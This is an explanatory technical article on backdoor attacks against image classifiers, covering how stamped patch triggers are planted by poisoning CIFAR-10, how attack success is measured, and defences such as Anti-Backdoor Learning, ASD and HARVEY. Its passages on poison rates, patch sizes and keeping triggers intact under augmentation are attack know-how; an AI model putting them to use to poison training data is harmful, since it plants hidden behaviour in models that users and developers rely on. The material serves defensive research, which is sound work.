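# How image classifiers learn and internally encode stamped patch triggers

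## What a stamped patch trigger is and how its effect is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn to do this from labelled examples. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in such a network. The network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but it assigns any picture containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, to a target class chosen by the attacker. The simplest kind of trigger is a stamped patch, a fixed, visible pattern that replaces the pixels in a small part of the picture, such as a white square in a corner.

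In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the attack its standard form. They copied a random share of the training images, pasted the trigger onto the copies, gave them the label they wanted the trigger to produce, and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner worked as a trigger. Across all 90 pairings of a source digit with a false label, the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of stamped digits, while the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On photographs of American road signs, a digitally added sticker about the size of a Post-it note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

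Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that most evaluations still use simple visible patches like these. They also found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (photographs), both small datasets. There is therefore much less evidence about other triggers and datasets.

### A poisoned CIFAR-10

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes including airplane and truck. The training set has 5,000 images per class (50,000 in total), and the test set has 1,000 per class (10,000 in total).

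Suppose the attacker picks "airplane" as the target class. From the 45,000 training images that show something else, the attacker takes 5,000, overwrites a 3×3 block in the bottom-right corner of each with white, and changes their labels to "airplane". The square covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, less than 1% of the image. The poison rate, the share of training images that carry the trigger, is 5,000 out of 50,000, or 10%. Half of the images labelled "airplane" are poisoned, because the class now contains 5,000 stamped images as well as 5,000 real airplanes.

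This version replaces training images with stamped copies, whereas Gu and colleagues added the copies to the training set. An earlier *SoK* on trigger design by Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) also replaced images, to keep the training set the same size. The choice slightly changes what a stated poison rate means, because 5,000 stamped copies make up 10% of a 50,000-image set if they replace originals but 9.1% if they are added.

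A poison rate of 10% can be more than an attacker needs. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues stamped a small grid on CIFAR-10 images, and the trigger worked on 100% of test images at a 10% poison rate and on 99.52% at 1%, which is 500 images. Small patches can fail, though. Abad and colleagues (2023) took networks already trained on other photographs and retrained mainly the last layer. At a fixed poison rate of 1%, the success rate of a black corner patch on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 40% to over 90% when the patch's side grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. The white square's side is 9.4% of the width, slightly above the largest size they tried.

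### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attacker wants it to stay high, because a poor score would lead the user to reject the model.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as a conditional probability:

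ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ]

where f is the trained network, T stamps the trigger onto image x, and y is the true class. For CIFAR-10 the evaluator sets the 1,000 test airplanes aside and stamps the other 9,000 images. If the network then calls 8,910 of them airplanes, the ASR is 8,910 / 9,000 = 99%.

Leaving out the airplanes can change the ASR substantially. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports 93.65% accuracy for a standard network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. If that network's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes and the square had no effect, it would classify about 0.7% of the 9,000 images as airplanes. With the real airplanes included, its ASR would be 10%, so an ASR that high can occur without any backdoor. Abad and colleagues (2023) measured ASR on a fully triggered test set, and their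 failed attacks often score near 10% on ten-class data and near 0% on a dataset with 200 classes, as expected if images from the target class are counted.

Poisoning usually lowers clean accuracy. Li and colleagues measured 85.43% clean accuracy with the grid patch at a 10% poison rate, against 89.12% without poison. Anyone with both figures would notice the drop, but a victim normally doesn't have the unpoisoned one. At poison rates of 2% and below, Abad and colleagues mostly found drops of less than one percentage point.

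A defence can lower the ASR without making the network classify stamped images correctly again. Wu and colleagues therefore use a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of stamped images that the network assigns to their true class. If the ASR is 2% and robust accuracy is 60%, the network assigns the remaining 38% of stamped images to other wrong classes.

These figures all depend on whether training uses data augmentation, random changes to the images such as crops and mirror flips. A common crop adds a four-pixel border to each side and cuts a random 32×32 window from the result. If the white square is flush with the corner, it stays whole in only 25 of the 81 possible windows and is cut out entirely in 32. Li and colleagues turned augmentation off to train their backdoored networks because it weakens the trigger. Tsipras and colleagues kept it and repeated the pattern in all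 four corners, so that some of it always stays in the image.

### Two kinds of attacker

A data-only attacker, such as someone who slips pictures into a public dataset, can alter training images and labels but cannot control how the model is trained. A training-controlling attacker trains the model and supplies the finished weights.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls training. In their scenario, a user sends a network design to an outside company, gets a trained network back, and checks its accuracy on images the company has never seen. They made little use of this control, changing the step size or batch size in some of the digit attacks so that training would converge. Stamping and relabelling images doesn't require control of training, so Wu and colleagues class BadNets as a data-poisoning attack. Li and colleagues list direct editing of the final weights as a separate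 threat, but whether the attacker edits the weights or controls training, the recipient has no trustworthy record of how the weights were produced.

A defender who trains a model on suspect data can follow every image through training, while one who downloads a finished model can only examine its weights and run images through it.

### What training changes inside the network

Training lowers a loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy loss. The network gives every class a probability, and the loss on one image is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the class in the image's label. With ten classes, the loss is 2.30 if the network gives them all equal probability and 0.01 if p = 0.99.

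A gradient step computes how the loss on a small batch of images changes with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the batch's average loss and η is the step size. Images that the network gets badly wrong affect the update more than images it already gets right. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, which takes about 391 steps for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. At a 10% poison rate, each batch contains about 13 stamped images on average.

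Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the input. At each position, it multiplies each filter's weights by the values underneath, adds up the products, and adds a constant. Each filter produces one output map, called a channel, and the numbers in the map are the channel's activations. Papers on pruning, which means switching off parts of a trained network, often call a whole channel a neuron. Many networks next apply batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and spread over the batch, then multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. Setting both learned numbers to zero switches the channel off. A ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero, so a channel outputs zeros if its filter matches nothing in the input.

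Detecting the white square is much simpler than telling cats from dogs, and one filter can in principle do it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a 3×3 filter over the red, green and blue channels has 27 inputs. If every weight is 1, the bias is −26 and batch normalisation is ignored, the output after the ReLU is 1 over pure white and 0 over any block whose values sum to 26 or less. A white lorry would also activate this filter, so a usable detector must also respond to the square's edges or position.

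### The patch as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where the stars were always in the top-right or bottom-left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise particular hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and did reasonably well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

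The metal token is a natural cue much like the stamped patch, but it predicted the diagnosis only loosely. The white square is an extreme case because it has the same pixel values in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. If the attacker draws evenly from the nine other classes, about 556 of the 5,000 training ships carry the square and the label "airplane", while the other 4,444 are still labelled "ship". A network that ignored the square could fit those 556 pictures only by memorising each one. A rule that assigns "airplane" to any image with the square fits all of them, along with the stamped images from every other class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) similarly describes the result as a shortcut from trigger to target label that bypasses the image's content.

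A natural shortcut, such as grass behind cows, helps a network on an ordinary test set because the test photographs also contain grass. Clean test images, however, do not contain the planted white square, so that shortcut does not directly affect the score, and clean accuracy cannot reveal it.

Relabelling the stamped images makes the patch useful as a shortcut for predicting their labels. When Tsipras and colleagues stamped only images that already belonged to the target class and left their labels unchanged, the attack largely failed. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. The network could classify those images from their ordinary features, so the patch added little.

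Very simple models can learn the rule too. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put the same 3×3 white square on handwritten digits and on small greyscale pictures of clothing. Logistic regression, which gives each pixel one weight per class and has no hidden layers, reached an ASR of 98.9% on the digits at a 10% poison rate, with clean accuracy a quarter of a percentage point below normal. Digits are an easy case for the attack because their corners are normally black, but *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports similar evidence on CIFAR-10. Early in training, a two-layer branch added to a deeper network and trained jointly with it had a higher ASR and lower clean accuracy than the deeper network.

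Other triggers lack some of the patch's properties. A blended trigger mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture, for example at 20% strength, so it is fixed but not local. WaNet, a warped trigger, bends the image slightly and leaves no distinct mark. Input-dependent triggers change from picture to picture. The Input-aware attack trains a generator to draw a new visible pattern for each image, while SSBA hides a text string in each image as a faint perturbation. WaNet and Input-aware also require an attacker who controls training, whereas blended triggers and SSBA do not. Findings may not transfer between any of these triggers and a white square.

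### Early learning and concentration

Much of the work on defences relies on the claim that networks learn a stamped patch early, usually in the first few epochs and well before the main task. Anti-Backdoor Learning depends on this because it picks out training images whose loss falls unusually fast. There are known exceptions. For example, in some of Wu and colleagues' runs, the loss fell more slowly on patched images than on clean ones, yet the final attack success rate was high. They suspect that augmentation was damaging a very small patch.

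The other claim is that a small set of channels in a convolutional network implements much of the rule. Fine-pruning, which removes channels that are inactive on clean images, relies on this claim. The idea goes back to Gu and colleagues, who found filters in the first layer of their digit network that appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger. Their road-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. A common measure of a channel's response to the trigger is the trigger-activated change (TAC), the average change in the channel's output when the trigger is added to a set of images. A high TAC shows that the channel responds to the trigger, but testing whether the backdoor needs that channel requires switching it off and measuring the ASR again.

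Neither claim implies the other. Every gradient step changes weights throughout the network, so a rule learned in the first epoch could easily end up spread over hundreds of channels. An attacker who controls training could also finish training on clean images and then write a patch detector into a single channel. The backdoor would then be as concentrated as possible, even though the network acquired it last.

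## Anti-Backdoor Learning: isolating images that are learned too quickly

Li and colleagues designed Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) for a defender who trains on suspect data without knowing what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. The defender first sets aside images whose loss is unusually low early in training, then uses them to break the link between the trigger and its target class.

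### The loss curves of nine attacks

The idea for Anti-Backdoor Learning came from comparing how quickly networks learn clean and poisoned images. Li and colleagues made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack. They trained a WideResNet-16-1, a small 16-layer convolutional network, on each version and plotted the average loss separately for clean and poisoned images. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones over the first few epochs. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs.

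The six faster attacks included the grid patch (BadNets) and a version of the patch attack that keeps the original labels and adds noise to the pictures. The other four were a blended trigger; Trojan, whose pattern an optimiser computes from a trained network; Dynamic, also called the Input-aware attack; and DFST, which restyles the whole picture. The three slower attacks were SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern; feature collision, which alters a picture until its internal features resemble those of another; and latent backdoor, which ties the trigger to features inside the network.

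Li and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are learned faster. The three slow attacks had the three lowest success rates, but this supports the claim only weakly, because two of them, SIG and latent backdoor, still reached 99.46% and 99.13%. Comparing poison rates gives better support. With the grid patch, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at 10% than at 5%, and faster at 5% than at 1%.

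Shen and Sanghavi reported in 2019 that networks are more accurate on clean images early in training, which conflicts with the finding that backdoored images are learned faster. Li and colleagues say this work covered only BadNets attacks, but that doesn't settle the conflict, because BadNets was one of the fast attacks in their own curves.

### Why deleting the low-loss images isn't enough

The simplest defence would be to train for about five epochs, delete the images with the lowest loss, and start again, but this would miss some poisoned images. The loss curves are averages, and some poisoned images still have a high loss when most have a low one. Even a few remaining poisoned images can be enough for an attack to work. Trojan and Dynamic worked with only 50 or 100. The grid patch worked almost as well with 500 as with 5,000, so a filter that caught 4,500 of those 5,000 would probably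 leave a fully working backdoor.

Isolating images later in training doesn't help, because by then the loss on clean images has fallen too. Li and colleagues trained a network normally on patched CIFAR-10 and took the 500 images with the lowest loss after epoch 20. Only 26% of them carried the patch, compared with about 10% in a random draw. The figure was 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, but 89% on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs.

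Deleting 500 images is little use on its own, even if all of them are stamped. When Li and colleagues removed 500 stamped images and retrained from scratch, the ASR stayed at 100%. They had to remove 20% of the dataset, or 10,000 images, before retraining brought it down to 11.21%, and at least 5,000 of those images were clean.

ABL therefore needs two things that a plain filter lacks: a way to keep the losses on clean images from falling as low as those on poisoned images, so that the selection is accurate, and a way to remove the backdoor using only a small part of the poisoned data.

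### Keeping the clean losses up

For the first 20 epochs, the defender replaces the usual loss ℓ on each image with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5.

The sign is +1 if the loss is above γ and −1 if it is below.

If an image has a loss of 1.4, the network gives its label a probability of e^−1.4, or about 0.25. This loss is above the threshold of 0.5, so the image contributes +1.4 to the total, and the gradient step lowers its loss as in ordinary training. An image with a loss of 0.2, whose label has a probability of about 0.82, is below the threshold and contributes −0.2. Lowering the total now means raising the image's loss, which lowers the probability the network gives the label. The switch happens at a probability of e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

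Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent because it raises a loss only when that loss has fallen below γ. This stops the losses on clean images from settling near zero. If it worked equally well on every image, it would also hold the losses on stamped images at 0.5, and the defender could not use loss to tell the two apart. Li and colleagues say that the losses on stamped images still drop below 0.5 because they fall so quickly.

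The gradient of the cross-entropy suggests how such an escape could happen. Its size with respect to the network's raw score for the label is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. The push that raises the loss is therefore about 0.39 for an image just under the threshold, but only 0.01 for an image whose loss has already dropped to 0.01. As a result, a clean image whose loss drifts slowly below 0.5 is pushed back up strongly, while a stamped image whose loss gets close to zero within a few steps is hardly pushed at all.

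At the end of epoch 20, the defender ranks all 50,000 images by loss and sets aside the 1% with the lowest loss. With γ = 0.5, all 500 of these images carried the patch, compared with 26% under ordinary training. Precision was also 100% on the road signs and the ImageNet subset, and remained so when Li and colleagues raised γ to 1.0 and 1.5. Larger values widened the gap between clean and poisoned losses, but training fluctuated more at 1.5.

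The exact formula doesn't seem to matter much. Flooding, an older technique against overfitting, uses the loss |ℓ − b| + b. This has the same gradient as the ABL loss if the defender applies it image by image and sets b = γ. Li and colleagues tried flooding with b = 0.5 against four attacks and got similar results, though slightly worse for Blend and Dynamic.

The choice of epoch 20 isn't critical either. Switching at epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40 gave final ASRs of 1.12%, 3.04%, 3.22% and 4.05% for the grid patch. Clean accuracy was highest at epoch 20.

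### Undoing a backdoor with 500 images

By now the network has learned the backdoor, and at a 10% poison rate about 4,500 stamped images are still among the other 49,500. The defender now minimises

(average loss on the other 49,500 images) − (average loss on the 500 isolated images).

Because the second part has a minus sign, training raises the loss on the isolated images, so the network unlearns them. Training no longer switches between lowering and raising the loss at a threshold.

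The 500 isolated images can outweigh 4,500 that teach the opposite, partly because the isolated images are averaged separately from all the others. Each isolated image therefore counts 99 times as much as one of the others. The 4,500 remaining stamped images make up only 9% of their group's average, while the isolated images make up all of theirs. If a stamped image produces a gradient of about the same size in either group, the push to break the rule is about 11 times as strong as the push to keep it.

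All the stamped images depend on the same rule. Raising the loss on a stamped ship weakens the network's response to the white square, so the loss also rises on a stamped truck, even if the truck isn't in the isolated set. This wouldn't work if the network had memorised each poisoned image separately. The clean images in the first average keep the network able to tell ships from trucks.

Li and colleagues tried ten other ways of using the same 500 images, and none of them worked. Shuffling the labels of the isolated images, for example, left the ASR at 99.98%. The shuffled images count no more than any others in training, and the 4,500 images with the attacker's label outnumber them nine to one. Some of these methods did better when the isolated set grew to 20% of the data. Shuffling then reduced the ASR to 30.23%, but another method, fine-tuning all layers on the remaining images, left it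 at 99.12%.

In the experiments, Li and colleagues trained for another 60 epochs after isolation, on the full dataset with augmentation, to restore the clean accuracy lost in the first stage. They then unlearned for the last 20 epochs with a very small step size of 0.0001.

### How well ABL works

ABL lowered the ASR of the grid patch from 100% to 3.04% at a 10% poison rate. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 85.43% to 86.11%, though some of that gain may come from augmentation, which the undefended network didn't have. Across ten attacks (the nine above and a composite attack that mixes features of existing classes), the average ASR fell from 97.73% to 7.69%.

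The defence was much less effective than average against some attacks, leaving an ASR of 16.23% for Blend, 18.46% for Dynamic and 29.81% for the composite attack. Li and colleagues suspect that a trigger mixed into the background is harder to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar patterns. The defence was also weakest against Blend on the road signs, where the ASR was 24.59%, and on the ImageNet subset, where it was 21.42%. The ASR for the grid patch was below 1% on both.

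Anti-Backdoor Learning then tests poison rates far higher than an attacker would need, while keeping the isolated set at 1%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 after ABL.

| Trigger | 10% poison | 50% poison | 70% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch (BadNets) | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

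The weights in the unlearning formula would lead us to expect a decline of this kind. At 50% poison, the stamped images left in training make up about half of the first average, so the push to break the rule is only twice as strong as the push to keep it. At 70% it is 1.4 times as strong. Even so, the defence hardly weakened against the grid patch. Clean accuracy fell, but mostly because so many labels were wrong. At 50% poison it was already down to 75.31% without a defence, and it was 70.52% with ABL.

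ABL isolates 1% of the data even if none of it is poisoned, so on a clean dataset the last stage would unlearn 500 clean images. In this test, that lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%. When there is a backdoor, isolating more images lowers the ASR further but also reduces clean accuracy more, and Li and colleagues recommend isolating less than 5%.

A low ASR after unlearning doesn't necessarily mean that the trigger has stopped working. Unlearning teaches the network that a stamped ship isn't an airplane, but not that it is a ship. *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports that plain gradient ascent can move the trigger's effect to other classes without removing it. The ASR would not show this, because it counts only images classified as the original target class. Robust accuracy would reveal it, but Li and colleagues report only the ASR and clean accuracy.

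### Sorting the whole dataset

Later defences mostly try to sort the entire dataset into clean and poisoned images and then train on the clean part. This avoids gradient ascent on the final network, but the sorting is harder. ABL only has to identify 500 poisoned images with confidence, while these defences also have to classify the images in the middle of the range, where the losses of clean and poisoned images overlap.

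*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces ASD, a method that needs ten verified clean images per class to start. The defender trains on these with their labels and on everything else without labels, then gradually moves the images with the lowest loss into the trusted pool. In ASD, low loss is a sign of a clean image, the reverse of ABL, because the network hasn't trained on the attacker's labels. It classifies a stamped ship as a ship, so the label "airplane" gives a high loss.

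Unusual or ambiguous clean images also have a high loss, so loss alone can't distinguish them from poisoned ones. To separate them, Gao and colleagues copy the network and train the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all its labels. The loss drops sharply on stamped images but only a little on difficult clean ones. The defender moves the images with the smallest drop into the trusted pool and discards the copy. Without this step, clean accuracy reached only about 80%. On a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) at 5% poison, the full method reached 93.4% clean accuracy against the patch, with an ASR of 1.2%.

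ASD's extra steps did not improve on ABL against the patch trigger, where ABL had 93.8% clean accuracy and a 1.1% attack success rate in the same comparison. ASD did better against other triggers. Against WaNet, the warped trigger, clean accuracy was 93.1% with ASD and 84.1% with ABL, because ABL isolated and then unlearned some clean images. ASD took about three times as long to run.

### HARVEY: training a network to be backdoored

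Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) argue in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that it is easier to build a good detector of poisoned images than of clean ones, because a detector of poisoned images has to learn only the backdoor, while a detector of clean images has to learn the main task, including its difficult cases. In their method, HARVEY, the defender trains a network to be as backdoored as possible, uses it to sort the data, and then discards the network.

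The sorting uses the reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is −Σ q(k) ln p(k), summed over the classes k, where p(k) is the network's probability for class k and q(k) is 1 for the class in the label and 0 for the rest. The reverse version swaps the two:

RCE = −Σ p(k) ln q(k).

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the defender replaces the zeros in q with a tiny number ε. The term for the labelled class vanishes because ln 1 = 0. Every other class contributes p(k) · C, where C = −ln ε, and the probabilities of those classes add up to 1 − p(y|x), where y is the label of image x. This leaves

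RCE = C · (1 − p(y|x)).

RCE is 0 if the network is certain of the label and C if it gives the label no probability, so the data can be split at the midpoint, C/2. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit and therefore no natural midpoint.

HARVEY then runs in four stages.

1. The defender trains a network normally for 20 epochs and takes the half of the dataset with the lowest RCE. With 5,000 stamped images in 50,000, a half that contained all of them would have a poison rate of 20%, twice that of the full dataset.

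2. The defender discards that network and trains a new one, the reference network, over 20 rounds. Each round begins with ten epochs on the current low-loss subset. These use ABL's local gradient ascent with γ = 0.01, which keeps the network from fitting the few clean images in the subset too closely. One epoch of unlearning follows on the images that the previous round classed as clean, restricted to those that the network still gets right. The defender then splits the whole dataset at C/2 and takes the lower half of the suspect part as the next subset, topped up so that no class disappears. Each round makes the network better at recognising the trigger and worse at everything else.

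3. The last reference network is so biased towards the target class that most real airplanes also have a low RCE and end up among the suspects. Deleting them would ruin that class. The reference network from the first round still separates real airplanes from stamped images, so the defender uses it to split the suspects again and returns those with a high RCE to the clean set.

4. A fresh network trains normally for 100 epochs on the clean set, with augmentation.

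Without the unlearning in stage 2, clean accuracy when defending against the patch attack fell from 93.34% to 86.69%, because the sorting threw out too many clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger also found that γ and the weight on unlearning must both stay small. At γ = 0.02, the reference network learned triggers that change from image to image, such as Input-aware, less well, and the sorting began to fail on them.

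### Which threshold HARVEY uses

Zhao and Wressnegger report setting ε to 10⁻⁵ and getting a threshold of C/2 ≈ 4.6052, but ε = 10⁻⁵ gives C = 11.513 and C/2 = 5.756. The printed threshold matches ε = 10⁻⁴, where C is 9.210. The appendix gives the threshold only as C/2 and mentions no other value of ε. The exponent is more likely to be the misprint, because the histograms in the conference version have axes that end at about 9 or 10, which fits ε = 10⁻⁴ but is too short for losses near 11.5.

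The value of ε makes little difference. Setting C · (1 − p) equal to C/2 gives p = 0.5 for any ε, so the rule is to suspect an image if the reference network gives its label a probability above one half. If the defender used a threshold of 4.6052 with ε = 10⁻⁵, the cut-off would only move to p = 0.6. The defender uses RCE only to sort the images, so ε doesn't affect the training of the network either.

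RCE ranks the images in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p, because both losses fall steadily as p rises. The half with the lowest RCE is therefore also the half with the lowest cross-entropy, and only the cut-off can differ. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced RCE with cross-entropy, they set the threshold at 5.0, which corresponds to p = 0.007, so an image counted as suspect if the network gave its label even a 1% chance. As a result, the final training set lacked clean images, and clean accuracy fell to 89.85%.

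This comparison reflects the cut-off more than the loss, but the cut-off may not explain the whole result. Anti-Backdoor Learning also tested a weighted sum of the two losses with a threshold of 5.0, which puts the cut-off close to p = 0.5, and clean accuracy was still only 90.90%.

### HARVEY beside four other defences

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with ABL and three other defences that need no verified clean images.

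Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD) first trains the network for 1,000 epochs without any labels, so that the attacker's labels can't shape its features. It then trains the last layer with labels for ten epochs. Clean images then have lower losses than poisoned ones, so the defender trusts the labels of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss and uses the rest without labels.

D-ST instead relies on the network's response changing more when the defender transforms a poisoned image than a clean one. It marks 20% of the images as clean, 5% as poisoned and the rest as uncertain.

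Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD) trains one network for only a few epochs, so that it learns mainly the backdoor, and then trains a second network to depend as little as possible on what the first one learned. Like HARVEY, CBD uses a backdoored network, but it doesn't use that network to delete images.

The patch was a coloured 2×2 square on CIFAR-10 and a small picture of an apple on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64 images. The poison rate was 10%. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and ASR second.

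| Defence | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.80% / 100% | 93.80% / 100% | 57.03% / 100% |
| ABL | 82.72% / 4.46% | 90.67% / 0.37% | 46.26% / 0.00% |
| DBD | 70.53% / 6.61% | 93.24% / 14.65% | 50.88% / 100% |
| D-ST | 89.04% / 99.97% | 92.27% / 0.01% | 56.10% / 0.16% |
| CBD | 87.95% / 1.06% | 88.19% / 1.48% | 49.21% / 0.27% |
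| HARVEY | 89.52% / 1.50% | 93.34% / 0.56% | 57.83% / 0.00% |

Against a patch, HARVEY's advantage over ABL and CBD is mainly in clean accuracy. All three brought the ASR below 5% in every case, but ABL lost between 3 and 11 percentage points of clean accuracy, while HARVEY lost less than half a point or gained slightly. ABL's results are also somewhat better than a defender could expect in practice. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the best γ varied from attack to attack, so they tried six values and reported the best result for each attack. Gao and colleagues tuned ABL in a similar way. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so can't use it to tune γ.

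D-ST and DBD failed because they did not separate stamped images from clean ones well enough. On the WideResNet, D-ST caught only 7.28% of the stamped images, and 9.96% of the data it classed as clean was poisoned, hardly better than in the original dataset. On the ResNet-18, DBD's trusted half contained about 730 stamped images, and on Tiny-ImageNet almost a fifth of the trusted half was poisoned.

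HARVEY caught every stamped image in all the CIFAR-10 tests with the patch, but it was less accurate on clean images. On the ResNet-18, it discarded about 4,000 of the 45,000 clean images, so only 56% of the images it discarded carried the patch. Losing those clean images lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For a sorting defence, missing a few hundred stamped images is much more dangerous than losing a few thousand clean ones.

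HARVEY's lead was larger on other triggers. Averaged over six attacks on the ResNet-18, the ASR was 0.85% with HARVEY, 11.23% with ABL, 16.41% with CBD, 25.46% with D-ST and 73.04% with DBD. Most of ABL's average came from WaNet, against which its ASR was 55.81%. HARVEY also worked on three other architectures, with an ASR between 0.51% and 0.63% for the patch, but all three were convolutional. Training on CIFAR-10 took 0.95 hours with HARVEY, 0.56 with ABL and 19.25 with DBD, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

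### Using the whole history of training

All the methods so far score an image by its loss at one moment or by the change in its loss over one epoch. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) instead averages the entropy of the network's output for each image over many epochs. Entropy, −Σ p(k) ln p(k), is 0 when one class has all the probability and, with ten classes, 2.30 when all are equally likely. Before averaging, the method rescales each epoch's entropies to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset.

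An image that the network fits in the second epoch and predicts confidently from then on has a very low accumulated entropy. A clean image that takes 15 epochs to learn has a higher one, even if the network predicts both with equal confidence by the end of training. In tests with a blended trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, selecting images by their scores from single epochs gave erratic results, which became less reliable towards the end of training as the gap between clean and poisoned images closed. Selecting by accumulated entropy gave a set with almost no poisoned images.

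The defender then trains only on images with high scores. This drops easy clean images together with the poisoned ones, but Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a network learns little from easy images anyway. Their method also includes unlearning, but it unlearns the uncertain images, to push them further from the poisoned ones. The defender does this by training on the uncertain images with softened labels, which still favour the original class but give it a lower probability. ABL instead uses gradient ascent, which can increase the loss without limit.

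Summing over epochs doesn't help if the network learns the stamped images late. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that early learning reliably reveals large triggers at high poison rates. It is unreliable when the trigger is small, the poison rate is low, or the attacker adds stamped images with correct labels. The number of target classes also matters. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), the loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly only when there was a single target class. With ten target classes, it was higher than the loss on clean images.

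## Why the patch is learned first

ABL and HARVEY work only if the network learns the patch before the main task, but a defender can use them without knowing why that happens. The existing explanations are all partial. One mainly concerns why a backdoor survives once the network has learned it, and another concerns how much poisoned data an attack needs rather than how quickly the network learns the patch.

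### Ten epochs for the patch

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a stamped patch. After 10 epochs, the attack success rate was already 100%, while clean accuracy was only 71%. After 100 epochs, clean accuracy had reached 94% and the attack success rate was still 100%.

Twelve other attacks put through the same test all reached an ASR of at least 93% by epoch 10, so the patch was not unusual in this. Ten epochs is too long an interval to show which triggers a network learns fastest. The loss curves that Li and colleagues drew for nine attacks are more informative because they separate within the first few epochs.

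Zhang and colleagues model this as two tasks learned in sequence, first the patch and then the main task. Ordinary training mixes patched and clean images throughout, so they also trained a network for 10 epochs on the poisoned dataset and then for 100 epochs on clean images alone. During the second stage, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91% and the ASR stayed at 100%. No image in that stage carried the patch, so the network could have lost the patch rule without any increase in its training loss. This stage is much like downloading a backdoored network and training it further on clean images.

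### Why clean training can leave the rule in place

To explain this persistence, Zhang and colleagues compare two sets of weights: θ_b, when the network has learned the backdoor, and θ_c, when it has gone on to learn the main task. Write f(x, θ) for the network's output on image x. Their orthogonality condition is that, for every stamped image x_b,

∇f(x_b, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b) = 0.

The gradient ∇f(x_b, θ_b) gives how much a slight change in each weight would change the output on the stamped image. The difference θ_c − θ_b is the change in the weights while the network learns the main task. If their product is zero, the weights have moved only in directions that don't affect the output on stamped images, at least for small moves.

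The theorem is that the output on stamped images then stays exactly the same, f(x_b, θ_c) = f(x_b, θ_b). The proof replaces the network with a linear approximation around θ_b:

f(x_b, θ_c) = f(x_b, θ_b) + ∇f(x_b, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b).

The condition makes the last term zero, which leaves the result. The theorem nearly restates its own condition, so its usefulness depends on whether real networks satisfy that condition.

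As a simple case, suppose one weight multiplies the output of a white-square detector, and the detector outputs zero on every clean image. The gradient for that weight is then zero on clean images, so training on them can't change it, except through weight decay, a common setting that slowly shrinks all weights.

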